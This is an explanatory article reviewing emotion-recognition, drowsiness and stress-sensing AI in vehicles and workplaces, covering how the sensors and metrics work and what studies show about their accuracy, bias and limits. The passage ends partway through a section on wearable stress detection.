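# Emotion-recognition and affect-sensing AI in vehicles and workplaces: accuracy, safety, consent and privacy

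## What these systems measure and what they claim to infer

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer what a person feels, such as anger or fear, from the face, voice, posture or bodily signals. Affect sensing is a broader term for any measurement of emotion, mood or stress by sensor. Carmakers and employers are interested in both, and in driver monitoring systems, which estimate whether a driver is drowsy or looking away from the road. People often draw very different conclusions from the same kinds of cameras and wristbands, and most disputes about accuracy, safety, consent and privacy depend on which conclusion is in question.

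An infrared camera in a lorry cab measures how much of the last minute the driver's eyelids have been drooping, and a buzzer sounds when that share grows. The system infers that the driver is sleepy, but the warning is useful even if she isn't, because she can't see the road with her eyes shut. Call-centre software measures the pitch, loudness and pace of an agent's voice, scores it for anger and shows the score to his supervisor. The agent may be angry, but he may also be in a hurry or straining to be heard over a bad line.

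### Emotion, mood, stress, drowsiness and distraction

An emotion is a fairly brief, pleasant or unpleasant response to something specific, such as a driver's anger at a car that has just cut in. It usually involves a change in the body, a change in behaviour and a conscious feeling, but these don't always occur together. Many people feel angry without scowling, for example. A mood lasts longer and often has no obvious cause. Psychologists disagree about the boundary between the two, and a few would drop "emotion" as a scientific category.

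Stress is tension in response to demanding or adverse circumstances. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, group it with anger under emotions because those are the two that driving researchers most often monitor for safety. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a person can be under great strain without being angry, and a manager who wants to help would respond differently to each.

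Drowsiness is a physical state between waking and sleeping, closer to hunger than to anger. Halin and colleagues distinguish it from fatigue, the tiredness that follows long physical or mental effort. A break relieves fatigue even without sleep, but drowsiness calls for sleep, if only a nap. In practice, detectors can hardly tell drowsiness from fatigue because the outward signs are mostly the same. According to *Emotion Recognition at Work Is Now Illegal in the EU* (Smith, 2026), the EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions does not cover a system that only flags tiredness.

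Distraction is a shift of attention from what safe driving requires to something else. It can involve the hands (reaching for a drink), the eyes (glancing at a phone), the ears (a ringing phone) or only the mind (daydreaming). Inattention is the broader term, because a drowsy driver may be inattentive with nothing competing for her attention.

The signals do not map neatly onto these definitions. The literature that Halin and colleagues surveyed links heart activity to every driver state they consider: drowsiness, mental workload, distraction (weakly), emotion, and being under the influence of alcohol or drugs. If a smartwatch shows a driver's heart rate jumping from 70 to 100 beats a minute, the cause could be a harder task, stress or alcohol. Heart rate falls with drowsiness, but a driver who brakes hard to avoid a collision will have a racing heart however sleepy she was a moment before.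 A detector that relied on heart rate alone could therefore classify her as alert at the wrong time.

Other signals are ambiguous too. A driver frowning into low sun looks much like one frowning at another motorist. Weaving within a lane can result from sleepiness, texting, mental overload or alcohol. Combining several signals is the usual remedy and it helps, but two ambiguous signals can both lead to the same wrong inference.

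### From sensor to action

In nearly all of these systems, a sensor produces a signal, software extracts a feature from it, a further step converts the feature into an inferred state, and a person or automated system acts on the result.

Eyelids make the easiest worked example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InCarEmo*, a set of in-car recordings made with the Chinese carmaker SERES, start with video of a driver's face. Software finds six points around each eye: the two corners, two points on the upper lid and, opposite them, two on the lower lid. It measures the gap between the lids at both places ($h_1$ and $h_2$) and the distance $w$ from corner to corner. The eye aspect ratio, or EAR, is the average gap divided by the width:

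$$\text{EAR} = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2w}$$

Driver-fatigue software divides the height of the eye opening by the width of the eye. An eye 30 pixels wide has a ratio of 0.33 when it is open 10 pixels and about 0.07 when it is open 2 pixels. The software then calculates PERCLOS, the standard measure of how much of the time the eyes are mostly closed, as the share of video frames in which the ratio is below a set threshold. If 270 of the 1,800 frames in a minute fall below the threshold, PERCLOS is 15%. The software uses a similar ratio for the mouth to detect yawns. A classifier then uses these numbers to label the driver as fatigued or not.

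Everything before this last step is geometry. People disagree about the threshold. The usual definition of PERCLOS counts the eye as closed when the lid covers at least 70% of the pupil, or 80% in some versions. But anyone with the video could check the measurement. "Fatigued" is an inference, and a sharper camera won't correct it if the link between eyelid closure and fatigue is weak for this driver.

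Voice systems follow the same steps. A microphone picks up the agent's speech, software extracts pitch, energy and pace, a model classifies these as "angry", and the system acts on that label. In *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Liu, Mengke and colleagues, 2026), a language model gives the driver a warning about the road, followed by a sentence or two of emotional support. Workplace designs go further. For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) read 86 US patent applications for such systems and found proposed actions ranging from "cheer up!" messages to hiring, firing and calling the police. One design would record which agents handle angry customers well and send them more angry customers.

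Most drowsiness detectors average over a window of several seconds to several tens of seconds, so the state they report as current is already slightly old. Halin and colleagues point out that a car travelling at 100 km/h can leave its lane in about two seconds, and they argue for systems that forecast drowsiness 10 to 20 seconds ahead.

### What the sensors physically record

An ordinary camera records visible light reflected from the face, hands and body. Software can use the images to estimate where the eyes point, how the head is turned and which facial muscles have moved. Near-infrared cameras allow the same estimates using light just beyond the visible range. The system can supply this light itself, so it works at night without dazzling the driver. Thermal cameras record heat and can detect breathing from small temperature changes below the nostrils.

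Microphones record changes in air pressure. Steering sensors record the angle of the wheel, which a car's internal data network already carries, so it costs almost nothing to collect. Drowsy drivers tend to make fewer small steering corrections and more large ones as they drift and then catch themselves. As driver assistance spreads, though, driving data is becoming less informative. Speed indicates little about the driver when adaptive cruise control sets it, as does lane position when the car steers itself.

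Skin conductance sensors pass a tiny current between electrodes and measure how easily it flows, which depends on sweat. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort or danger, controls this sweating involuntarily. Heart rate can be measured with electrodes in the steering wheel (which work only if both hands touch them), electrodes in the seat, a watch, or a camera that tracks faint changes in skin colour with each pulse. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp that brain activity produces. It shows the most substantial bodily changes as a person grows drowsy, but in 2021 Halin and colleagues judged it nearly impossible to use reliably and unobtrusively in a moving car.

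The design in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) adds heart and skin signals to video because stress, workload and reduced readiness may leave no distinctive visible sign. But as the Emotional AI Lab, a research group that studies these technologies, puts it, "What a system detects is never quite what a person feels." A skin sensor records sweat, which a hot cab also causes, and inferring stress from sweat is the same kind of step as inferring anger from a frown.

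### Naming a feeling

Systems that infer emotion commonly describe it in one of two ways. Some follow basic emotion theory, which holds that there are a few distinct emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. These systems pick one label from a list. Others rate a person on two scales, arousal (how activated the person is, from sleepy to highly excited) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is). Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, relaxation is pleasant and low in arousal, and distress is unpleasant and high in arousal.

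The two-scale approach needs less evidence, since it is easier to tell that someone is worked up than to tell why. It is also less informative, because anger and fear both combine high arousal with unpleasant valence, and a supervisor or a car should presumably respond to them differently. Drowsiness is near the bottom of the arousal scale and has no particular valence, which is one reason it makes little sense to call it an emotion.

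Boyd and Andalibi found that patent applications differed in how they classified emotion. Two detected only anger, with output as simple as angry or not. Others used arousal and valence, or lists of 3 to 22 emotions, which were more often the applicant's own than the standard six. Most assumed that outward expression reveals inner feeling, but one gave separate probabilities for the emotion a person expresses and the one they feel, reasoning that extreme sadness may be expressed as anger.

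### Right answers and how to count them

Researchers measure a system's accuracy by comparing its outputs with labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth. For inner states, these labels are less reliable than the term implies.

Drowsiness researchers often use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness from one to nine. These ratings have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but they do come from the person being studied. Researchers who study mental workload can set its level in advance by giving people a task. In the "n-back" test, a driver hears a string of numbers and says whether each one matches the number heard, for example, two places earlier. A longer gap means a heavier load.

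Emotion is harder to measure. Yang and colleagues had a language model write roughly 2,000 dialogues with emotion labels, which human annotators reviewed. They then trained 25 participants to perform the scripts in parked cars, and re-recorded clips in which the expression didn't match the intended label. Three experts labelled each clip and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). So "angry" in this dataset means that a script called for anger and the experts found the performance convincing, whatever the participant felt. This is a reasonable way to build a first dataset, but a model that scores well on it has learned to recognise acted anger in a stationary car.

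Boyd and Andalibi point out that when human labellers supply the answers, an accuracy figure measures how closely the software matches the labellers. A system with no errors by this measure would also reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Of the 86 applications Boyd and Andalibi read, 41 did not describe any training data.

Counting is simple once there are labels. In an invented example, software analyzes 1,000 calls, and the ground-truth labels mark the agent as angry in 50 of them.

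| | Agent angry | Agent not angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags anger | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Software does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here only 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten flags fall on agents who weren't angry. A manager couldn't predict this from sensitivity and specificity alone, because precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the state is. Accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is an even worse guide. It is 89.5% here, but software that never flagged anyone would score 95%.

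### Where these systems are in use in 2026

Cars are the clearest case of mass deployment, and their systems monitor drowsiness and distraction. *Worried about Flock cameras?* (Poultney, 2026) reported that by July 2026 all new cars in the EU needed a camera aimed at the driver. Emotion recognition in cars is at an earlier stage, at least in published research. Liu and colleagues trained their prototype on a public collection of emotional speech recordings, which they paired artificially with photographs of roads, and they present it as a feasibility test. In commercial fleets, the typical product is a drowsiness alarm, such as the one described in *The trouble with emotion-reading AI* (2026) that goes off when a lorry driver dozes.

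Emotion scoring of workers has gone furthest in call centres. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its agents' voices, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, a summary of a feature in The Atlantic. Tech Brew adds that the software shows agents a coffee cup if they sound tired, so it infers both manner and sleepiness from the same audio. Vendors also sell software that analyses the sentiment of staff messages on Slack and tools that score job candidates' faces and voices.

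It is hard to say how many employers use these systems. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries rightly listed "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails" and "worker fatigue or alertness" as separate items among employers' monitoring tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), written for the trade unions that advise the OECD, reports that 55% of US firms monitored workers' conversations. But that figure would include a firm that only searches emails for banned words, so it is not an estimate of how many firms score emotion.

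Wellbeing tools and wearables are mostly at an earlier stage of deployment. IBM's *The workplace learns to feel* describes companies testing software that flags stress, frustration and disengagement. The furniture maker Framery has tried out an office chair with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Wristbands that record heart rate and skin conductance have long been used in stress research, and a head-mounted drowsiness meter was on sale by 2021. Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, is somewhere between a pilot and a product. The Decoder calls it a pilot that rates employees' friendliness, while KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) says the company announced a rollout and describes a check on whether cashiers say please and thank you. If the friendliness rating consists only of that check, it measures word choice rather than emotion.

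Patents are the weakest evidence of use, but they show what companies have thought worth protecting. Boyd and Andalibi studied 86 applications dating from 1998 to 2020. Customer service was the most common industry named in them, and IBM had filed 16. Companies have continued to file. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists a Microsoft filing on recording body language and expressions in meetings, an Amazon one on tracking emotion through the voice and an Nvidia one on inferring it from audio. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) describes a device that would record its owner all day and guess at feelings from sighs and laughter.

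Companies never bring most patents to market, and a working prototype may not get there either. Some years ago WeWork, the office-rental company, built a prototype that would have used cameras and listening devices to track moods across its shared offices, but it never went into use. According to The Irish Times, an uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high happiness score.

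## Inferring emotion from the face and voice

Emotion software starts from a face or a voice and reasons back to a feeling. People do this to one another all day, so the reasoning seems obvious, but it depends on five claims:

1. An emotion reliably produces its own expression or tone of voice.
2. Other states rarely produce the same expression or tone.
3. The labels in the training data record what people felt.
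4. Driving or working does not change how people show emotion.
5. All of this holds for different people and cultures.

None of these has to hold perfectly. A loose link between anger and scowling might still be useful to a carmaker, depending on what the car does with the information. But even software that caught every scowl could detect anger no more reliably than scowling indicates it.

### How often a feeling shows

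Psychologists have argued about how feelings relate to faces since Darwin published a book on the subject in 1872. In basic emotion theory, each emotion has a core facial pattern. For anger, it is a scowl, with lowered brows, wide eyes and tight lips. Supporters of the theory say that people scowl often enough when angry, though not always, and rarely enough otherwise, for an onlooker to infer anger from a scowl.

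To test whether an emotion produces a predicted pattern of facial movements, researchers expose volunteers to something likely to provoke that emotion and record which muscles move. Most use the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement (4 for lowered brows, 12 for raised lip corners). They then count how often the predicted pattern appears.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of whether happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise occur together with their predicted facial expressions. On average, the full expression appeared in about 13% of emotional episodes, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. They also correlated how strongly people reported feeling an emotion with how strongly their faces showed it, and found an average correlation of .30, where 0 means no relation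 and 1 a perfect one. Disgust was the most closely linked to its expression and surprise the least.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version of the same meta-analysis, covering 76 studies and 4,487 people, as a main source for *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review by psychologists and computer scientists. They accept that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But they rate the evidence for a reliable link as weak, because in most cases the volunteers' faces did something other than what the theory predicted.

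A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It found the association to be up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology.

Both sides can be right. A correlation of .30 is plenty for a psychologist who wants to know whether faces and feelings are related at all. It is thin for anyone who wants to know about one driver. Suppose that the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$. Someone sees only whether a person's expression is stronger or weaker than average and guesses the same about the feeling. The share of correct guesses is

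$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

With $r = .30$ this comes to about 60%, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

A better defence of the theory is that the measurements are poor. As Barrett and colleagues point out, nobody has an independent test of whether a person is afraid. Researchers either ask the person or assume that an electric shock causes fear rather than irritation. Mistakes here make a real link look weaker than it is, so the true correlation may well be above .30. But that doesn't help a carmaker much, because its software has to learn from the same sorts of judgment.

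### What else a scowl can mean

A rare sign can still be useful if only one condition causes it. A rash that only measles caused would identify measles even if three in four patients never developed the rash.

There is less evidence on how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion, because most studies of spontaneous expression don't report it. People are known to scowl when they are confused or concentrating, and some smile when they are angry. People can also fake the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes and which psychologists long took as a sign of real happiness.

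In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied portraits from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors short scenarios to play. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers had 839 people rate the emotions in the scenarios, and three trained coders recorded the facial muscle movements in 604 of the photographs.

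The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and half of their scowls came in scenarios about something else, so as a sign of anger, a scowl had about 30% sensitivity and 50% precision. Anger was the most common emotion in the set, with 128 of the 604 scenarios. It is presumably rarer on an ordinary commute, so a larger share of scowls there would be false alarms.

Stronger emotions did not produce the predicted expressions more often when Le Mau and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 444 most intense scenarios. Across the nine expressions they could check, the average share that appeared with the wrong emotion rose from 58% to 77%, possibly because intense scenes tend to mix emotions. The expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable, more so than the rest.

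The study used still photographs of people acting, so it leaves out timing, which may carry information. Actors want to be understood, which should push them towards recognisable expressions, though good actors also avoid cliché. Barrett, a prominent critic of basic emotion theory, is a co-author of this study too, which is a reason to want replication by others. However, the pooled figures from Durán and Fernández-Dols, who work separately from her, support the same conclusion.

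### What the labels record

Training data consist of pictures or recordings that someone has labelled with a word. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that research on faces has confused three questions: how faces move when people feel something, how accurately onlookers infer that feeling, and how onlookers respond to a face whatever the person feels. Labels from onlookers can be used to answer only the third question.

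Listeners' judgements are enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether call-centre agents sound irritable to customers. They become a problem when a manager uses them to tell an agent that he was angry, because how he sounded may not match what he felt.

Results can look good on in-car datasets such as InCarEmo, which Yang and colleagues recorded with trained performers in parked cars. It has 3,600 Chinese clips in six classes: neutral, happy, sad, angry, surprised and anxious. Their best model classified 82.25% of the test clips correctly. They also trained versions on each input separately.

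| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words only | 42% |
| Video only | 71% |
| Voice only | 74% |
| Video and voice | 81% |
| Video, voice and words | 82% |

Random guessing among six labels would give about 17%, so this score is well above chance. The performers in the test set did not appear in the training set, so the model could not simply have memorised their faces. But the test set held only two or three of the 25 performers, so the score is weak evidence of how much accuracy varies from one driver to the next.

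The larger problem is that clips were re-recorded when the expression didn't match the script. This excludes angry drivers with blank faces, and the pooled laboratory studies suggest that such people are the majority of angry people. The 82% accuracy therefore means that the model can usually tell which emotion a person is trying to show. Nobody can calculate from these clips how often it would notice an emotion that a driver isn't trying to show or is trying to hide.

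General-purpose AI models do well on this test with no extra training. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 76% using video frames and the text of the dialogue. It had an advantage because Yang and colleagues had used it to write the dialogues. Newer models would very likely score higher, but a higher score on the same labels would mean closer agreement with the scripted emotion, not necessarily with what the driver felt.

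Voice software has the same weakness. Before Yang and colleagues trained extensively on the performances, general speech models scored between 16% and 25% from the voice alone, which is close to guessing. The rise to 74% came from learning how these particular performers acted anger and sadness. Liu and colleagues trained their prototype for drivers on CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech by actors. They cut the recordings into three-second clips and added echo and noise to make them sound more like speech in a car, but the emotions are still acted.

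Natural recordings, such as podcasts, are better than acted ones because the speakers aren't performing scripted emotions. But listeners usually label these recordings too, so a good score shows that the software's labels match the listeners'. To test whether software detects felt anger in a voice, researchers would need speakers to report their feelings at the time. Even those reports are imperfect, partly because some people have trouble putting their emotions into words, a condition called alexithymia.

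### At the wheel

Barrett and colleagues report that accuracy depends on the setting even in the simpler task of detecting facial muscle movements. In good laboratory conditions, with a well-lit face seen from the front, software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time. In a 2017 competition, 38 algorithms were trained on a million images and then tested on less controlled ones. Accuracy fell below 83%, and a combined measure of missed movements and false alarms, on which 1 is perfect, was below .65.

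Software has improved since then, but people in a car may not show anything on their faces for it to detect. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator of a self-driving car at a Siemens site in Leuven. The simulator reproduced the motion of a real car on a test track as it took a right-hand bend and then braked for a stop sign. The car drove either calmly or more aggressively, and in some rides a pedestrian crossed the road. Participants turned a knob throughout to rate their comfort from 0 to 10.

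The knob showed that the ride worked as intended. Comfort dropped most when the car drove aggressively with the pedestrian present. When the car drove calmly, the pedestrian made no significant difference, and some people said that seeing the car stop in good time increased their trust.

The researchers ran facial emotion software only on the most alarming version, where any effect should be clearest. They excluded eight people, some for inconsistent ratings and others because the software couldn't reliably detect their expressions. Fifteen of the remaining 24 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and the software classed them as neutral both times they experienced it. Of the nine who reacted, eight looked happy and four looked surprised; some showed both. Fear was never anyone's dominant expression and made up 0.19% of the software's accumulated confidence scores, compared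 with 92% for neutral.

The happy faces typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, so they may have expressed relief. If so, a car that classified them as contentment would have misjudged the passenger's reaction to its braking.

The software had done well on nearly 30,000 internet photographs, but it was relatively poor at recognising fear, which it often confused with sadness or surprise. The webcam was above eye level for many people, and some wore bulky eye-tracking glasses. A second published model was worse and labelled every face neutral, including expressions the team had deliberately exaggerated. But the faces really were mostly blank. When the researchers themselves compared the video with the knob ratings, they found no visible reactions that the main software had missed.

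The participants may also have stayed calm because they knew nobody would be hurt in a simulator, but they reported clear discomfort using the knob. Van Elburg and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator experiment in which software classified 31,180 images of passengers in critical situations. It labelled 94.3% of the images neutral and none fearful.

They had more success training a neural network to predict the comfort rating from five seconds of skin conductance and the car's acceleration. Its predictions correlated with the ratings of each of 14 people whose data it had not been trained on. They counted a prediction as correct if it came within one to two points of the rating, depending on where it fell on the scale. By that measure the network was right 65.1% of the time with both inputs, 62.9% with acceleration alone and 55.5% with skin conductance alone.

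Most of the useful information came from the car. Every ride in a given style had identical motion, so the network could do well by learning how people typically felt at each point on the route. The paper acknowledges this, and the result may therefore not carry over to other roads. Skin conductance seemed to help account for differences between individuals, though it can't separate fear from other kinds of arousal.

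### At the desk

Offices pose a different problem, because people who work alone at a screen have little reason to show emotion. *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) studied 15 people in mostly research-focused jobs at a large technology company. For one working day, software used a webcam to score their faces for seven emotions and neutral, and about every half hour they wrote down how they felt. The software was a strong example of its kind. Its developers measured its accuracy at around 87%, using labels from crowd workers.

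For 11 of the 15 people, the software's leading label was neutral in every interval of the day. Kaur and colleagues then took the strongest emotion other than neutral and grouped both the software's readings and the diary entries as positive, negative or neutral. The two matched in 35.4% of the 215 moments for which both were available. Choosing among the three categories at random would produce a match about a third of the time.

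The interviews suggest why. The software read one participant's yawns as surprise. It labelled another, who is short and sits well back looking up at the screen, as angry. A third thought the readings of contempt came from glancing sideways whenever someone walked past the office. In each case the software detected a real movement but misinterpreted it.

When the participants saw the results the next day, they still judged 85% of the readings accurate. The charts they saw combined the emotion labels with records of their typing and mouse use, and most had expected the tool to do badly. Some may have meant that the labels matched how their faces had looked. The 85% figure is a poor guide to the software's accuracy, and it is a little worrying that people so readily accept a plausible chart of their feelings when it differs from what they wrote in their own diaries.

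The study was small, covering fifteen people for one day, and half-hourly diary entries are a crude record of emotion. But it is one of the few that compare this software's readings during ordinary work with the workers' own reports.

### Different people and cultures

Much of the evidence for universal expressions comes from experiments in which people match a face to an emotion from a short list. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) instead asked 43 Hadza adults in northern Tanzania and 45 adults in the United States to describe six posed faces in their own words. The Americans gave the expected emotion 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. The Hadza also used fewer words for mental states of any kind. According to the paper, short lists have inflated agreement enough to make invented emotions and made-up vocal sounds look universal.

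This experiment tested how people interpret facial expressions, not which ones they make, so the Hadza may still scowl when they're angry. The result matters for software because people label the training data, and a model trained on labels from one culture will learn that culture's conventions.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a large study of people in North America, Europe and Japan who watched 2,185 evocative videos. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across the three regions, though Japanese expressions were often more subtle. The average facial response to a video very accurately predicted the average feeling it caused. Individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things. Averaging over many people cancels much of that variation, so a film studio can infer an audience's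 average reaction to a trailer from their faces much more reliably than a fleet manager can infer one driver's feelings.

The software can also introduce differences between groups. Van Elburg and colleagues listed skin tone, glasses and a downward gaze among the reasons the software failed to detect expressions. If these failures are more common in dark-skinned drivers, a study that excludes those failures will report an accuracy that doesn't apply to those drivers.

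In the office study, the software detected a trace of sadness for at least 90% of the day in all nine women and in few of the men. Kaur and colleagues consider this consistent with earlier research on gender differences in expression. It could just as well mean that the software misclassifies women's concentrating faces as sad. A supervisor could not tell from the scores which explanation was correct.

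Language affects how accurately emotion can be recognised from the voice. Yang and colleagues made an English version of their clips by translating the dialogue and synthesising English speech. Accuracy from the video hardly changed, but accuracy from the voice fell from 74% to 48%. Some of that drop may be due to the synthetic speech, about 40% of which they had already discarded as faulty.

Age affects the rules people learn about when to show emotion, and disability can change the expression itself. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face, and a stroke can paralyse one side of it, so software that equates a still face with a neutral mood would be wrong about many people with either condition. A stammer might similarly distort a voice score. Measuring how much error rates differ by race, age or disability would require large numbers of people in each group, but the car, simulator and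 office tests had only 25, 24 and 15 participants respectively.

### Context, baselines and other repairs

Defenders of emotion recognition accept much of this criticism of single faces but say that better systems will overcome it. The most natural suggestion is to add context, which people certainly use. Le Mau and colleagues asked one group to rate the actors' faces alone, another the scenarios alone, and a third both together. Ratings of the scenarios alone predicted the combined ratings better (median correlation .84) than ratings of the faces alone did (.66). Anger was the only emotion for which the face mattered more.

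Adding context also gave the biggest improvement in the office study. Kaur and colleagues knew from the interviews that the software often scored deep concentration as negative, so they changed negative and neutral readings to positive whenever someone was typing or clicking a lot and leaning towards the screen. Agreement with the diaries rose to 58.6%. They designed the rule around the same 15 people they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on others.

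But in the simulator, the car's motion predicted discomfort about as well without the sweat sensor as with it, and facial data didn't help. A system that relies on context in this way infers what people usually feel in a situation, so it will be wrong about people who differ, such as a passenger who enjoys hard cornering. It is also unclear why an employer who knows that the workload is heavy needs a camera on anybody's face.

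Combining several signals raised accuracy in InCarEmo from 74% for the best single input to 82%. The face, voice and words agreed in those clips because the performers were following a script, but real signals often disagree. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that a face might show whether a rise in skin conductance is pleasant or unpleasant, but some of their participants smiled while they were uncomfortable, so their discomfort would have been misread as pleasure.

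Personal baselines are meant to keep software from misreading people whose resting faces look cross. The software learns what is normal for each user and reports only departures from it. Kaur and colleagues tried a version of this, removing each person's ever-present emotions and counting only the spikes, but the match with the diaries rose only from 35.4% to 36.3%. A baseline can correct a constant error like the women's "sadness", but it can't detect an emotion that the face or voice doesn't show. The same person's reactions also aren't very consistent. Of the nine simulator participants who reacted visibly, only one reacted with the same intensity when the ride was repeated. Half of the others reacted less strongly, and the rest showed no similar reaction.

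The last suggestion is to report only valence and arousal instead of named emotions. The office study already tested valence, because Kaur and colleagues had reduced everything to positive, negative or neutral before they got 35.4%. Arousal may be easier to detect, at least from sweat, since skin conductance distinguished the calm rides from the aggressive ones in the simulator.

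## Inferring stress from the body

Hardly anyone can fake or hide a change in sweating or heartbeat, which is an advantage over faces and voices. Stress monitors measure both with a watch, a ring, or electrodes on the chest and hands. The usual signals are skin conductance, heart rate, and heart-rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. All three depend on the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and gut without conscious effort.

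### What the signals respond to

The sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system speeds up the heart during effort or danger, and the parasympathetic branch slows it down at rest. Only the sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a more direct sign of sympathetic activity than heart rate. The slow component of skin conductance drifts with general arousal. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* (2026) links the fast component to how new, intense or personally significant an event is. A sudden noise, for example, produces a short peak after about a second and a half, as sweat fills the glands.

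Heart-rate variability is less intuitive. A healthy heart at rest doesn't beat like a metronome, because parasympathetic signals keep adjusting its pace from beat to beat. During effort or alarm those signals weaken and the beats become more even. One common measure, RMSSD, takes the difference between each interval and the next, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root:

$$\text{RMSSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(I_{i+1}-I_i)^2}$$

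Here $I_i$ is the length of the $i$th interval and $n$ is the number of differences. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give an RMSSD of about 54 milliseconds. Intervals of 600, 605, 598 and 603 milliseconds give about 6, which suggests that the body is much more activated.

These measurements don't identify what activated the sympathetic nervous system. Suppose a delivery driver's heart rate rises from 72 to 90 beats per minute and her skin conductance goes up by half. A van may have just pulled out in front of her. She may have finished a large coffee, since caffeine stimulates the sympathetic system. The cab heater may be stuck on, so she is sweating and her heart is pumping more blood to the skin to cool her down. Or her manager may have phoned to offer her a permanent job. The sensors can record much the same rise in each case, but most people would call only the near miss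 stressful.

The timing of a change in the body's signals helps a little in identifying its cause. A stuck heater causes a slow rise and a near miss a sharp peak, but a phone call with good news can cause a peak just as sudden. The car's brake data would distinguish the near miss from the call, but most of the explanation would then come from the car rather than the body. Motion sickness is another possible cause (Van Elburg et al.).

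### The Boston drives

*Detecting Stress During Real-World Driving Tasks Using Physiological Sensors* (Healey and Picard, 2005) is the best-known early attempt to measure drivers' stress. Drivers wore sensors on the chest, shoulder, hand and foot and followed a fixed route of more than 20 miles in greater Boston. Each drive began and ended with 15 minutes in a parked car with eyes closed. In between, the drivers went down a busy main street, along a highway and back.

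The researchers took 112 five-minute segments from 24 drives and reduced each to 22 numbers, such as average heart rate and the count of skin conductance peaks. A simple statistical classifier then sorted the segments into low, medium and high stress, and got 109 right, or just over 97%.

Healey and Picard labelled stress by driving condition, with "low" for resting in the garage, "medium" for the highway and "high" for the city street. They checked this assumption with questionnaires, in which drivers on average rated the city most stressful and the garage least. Two people also counted signs of stress in videotapes of 16 drives and found the most in the city. But those signs included stops, turns, bumps in the road and changes of gaze, which show that a drive is busy rather than that the driver is stressed. An average rating is also weak evidence about any one segment. One driver became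 agitated during the final rest because they needed the toilet, but the label was still "low".

The 97% figure is how accurately the classifier used bodily signals to tell whether someone was resting with eyes closed, driving on a highway or driving in a city. Steering and braking take effort, which changes heart rate and breathing even in a contented driver. To show that the classifier detected stress rather than the driving task, the study would have needed to test it on relaxed drivers in the city and worried drivers on the highway.

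The figure is also a poor guide to how well the classifier would work on new drivers. Three people made 21 of the original 27 drives. The researchers tested the classifier on one segment at a time after training it on the other 111, which would normally have included segments from the same driver and often the same trip. They also adjusted the signals using the rest period at the start of each drive, which gave the system a personal baseline.

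Their proposed uses were modest, such as diverting phone calls or dimming navigation prompts when the driver seemed overloaded. They expected a lag of one to three minutes. Sending a call to voicemail by mistake does little harm.

### People the model has met

Later researchers have measured how much it helps to have the test person in the training data. *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection* (Oliver and Dakshit, 2025) used WESAD, a public set of laboratory recordings from 15 people aged 24 to 35 who wore a chest device through neutral, stressful and amusing conditions. The study trained the same small neural network on one signal at a time and tested it in two ways. The "new person" test trained on 14 people and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each person. The "known people" test trained and tested on different one-second slices of recordings from the same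 15 people.

| Signal | New person | Known people |
|---|---|---|
| Heart (electrocardiogram) | 83% | 99.9% |
| Movement (best of three directions) | 80% | 99.8% |
| Skin conductance | 75% | 99.95% |
| Breathing | 69% | 99.95% |
| Muscle activity | 61% | 99.9% |
| Skin temperature | 55% | 99.9% |

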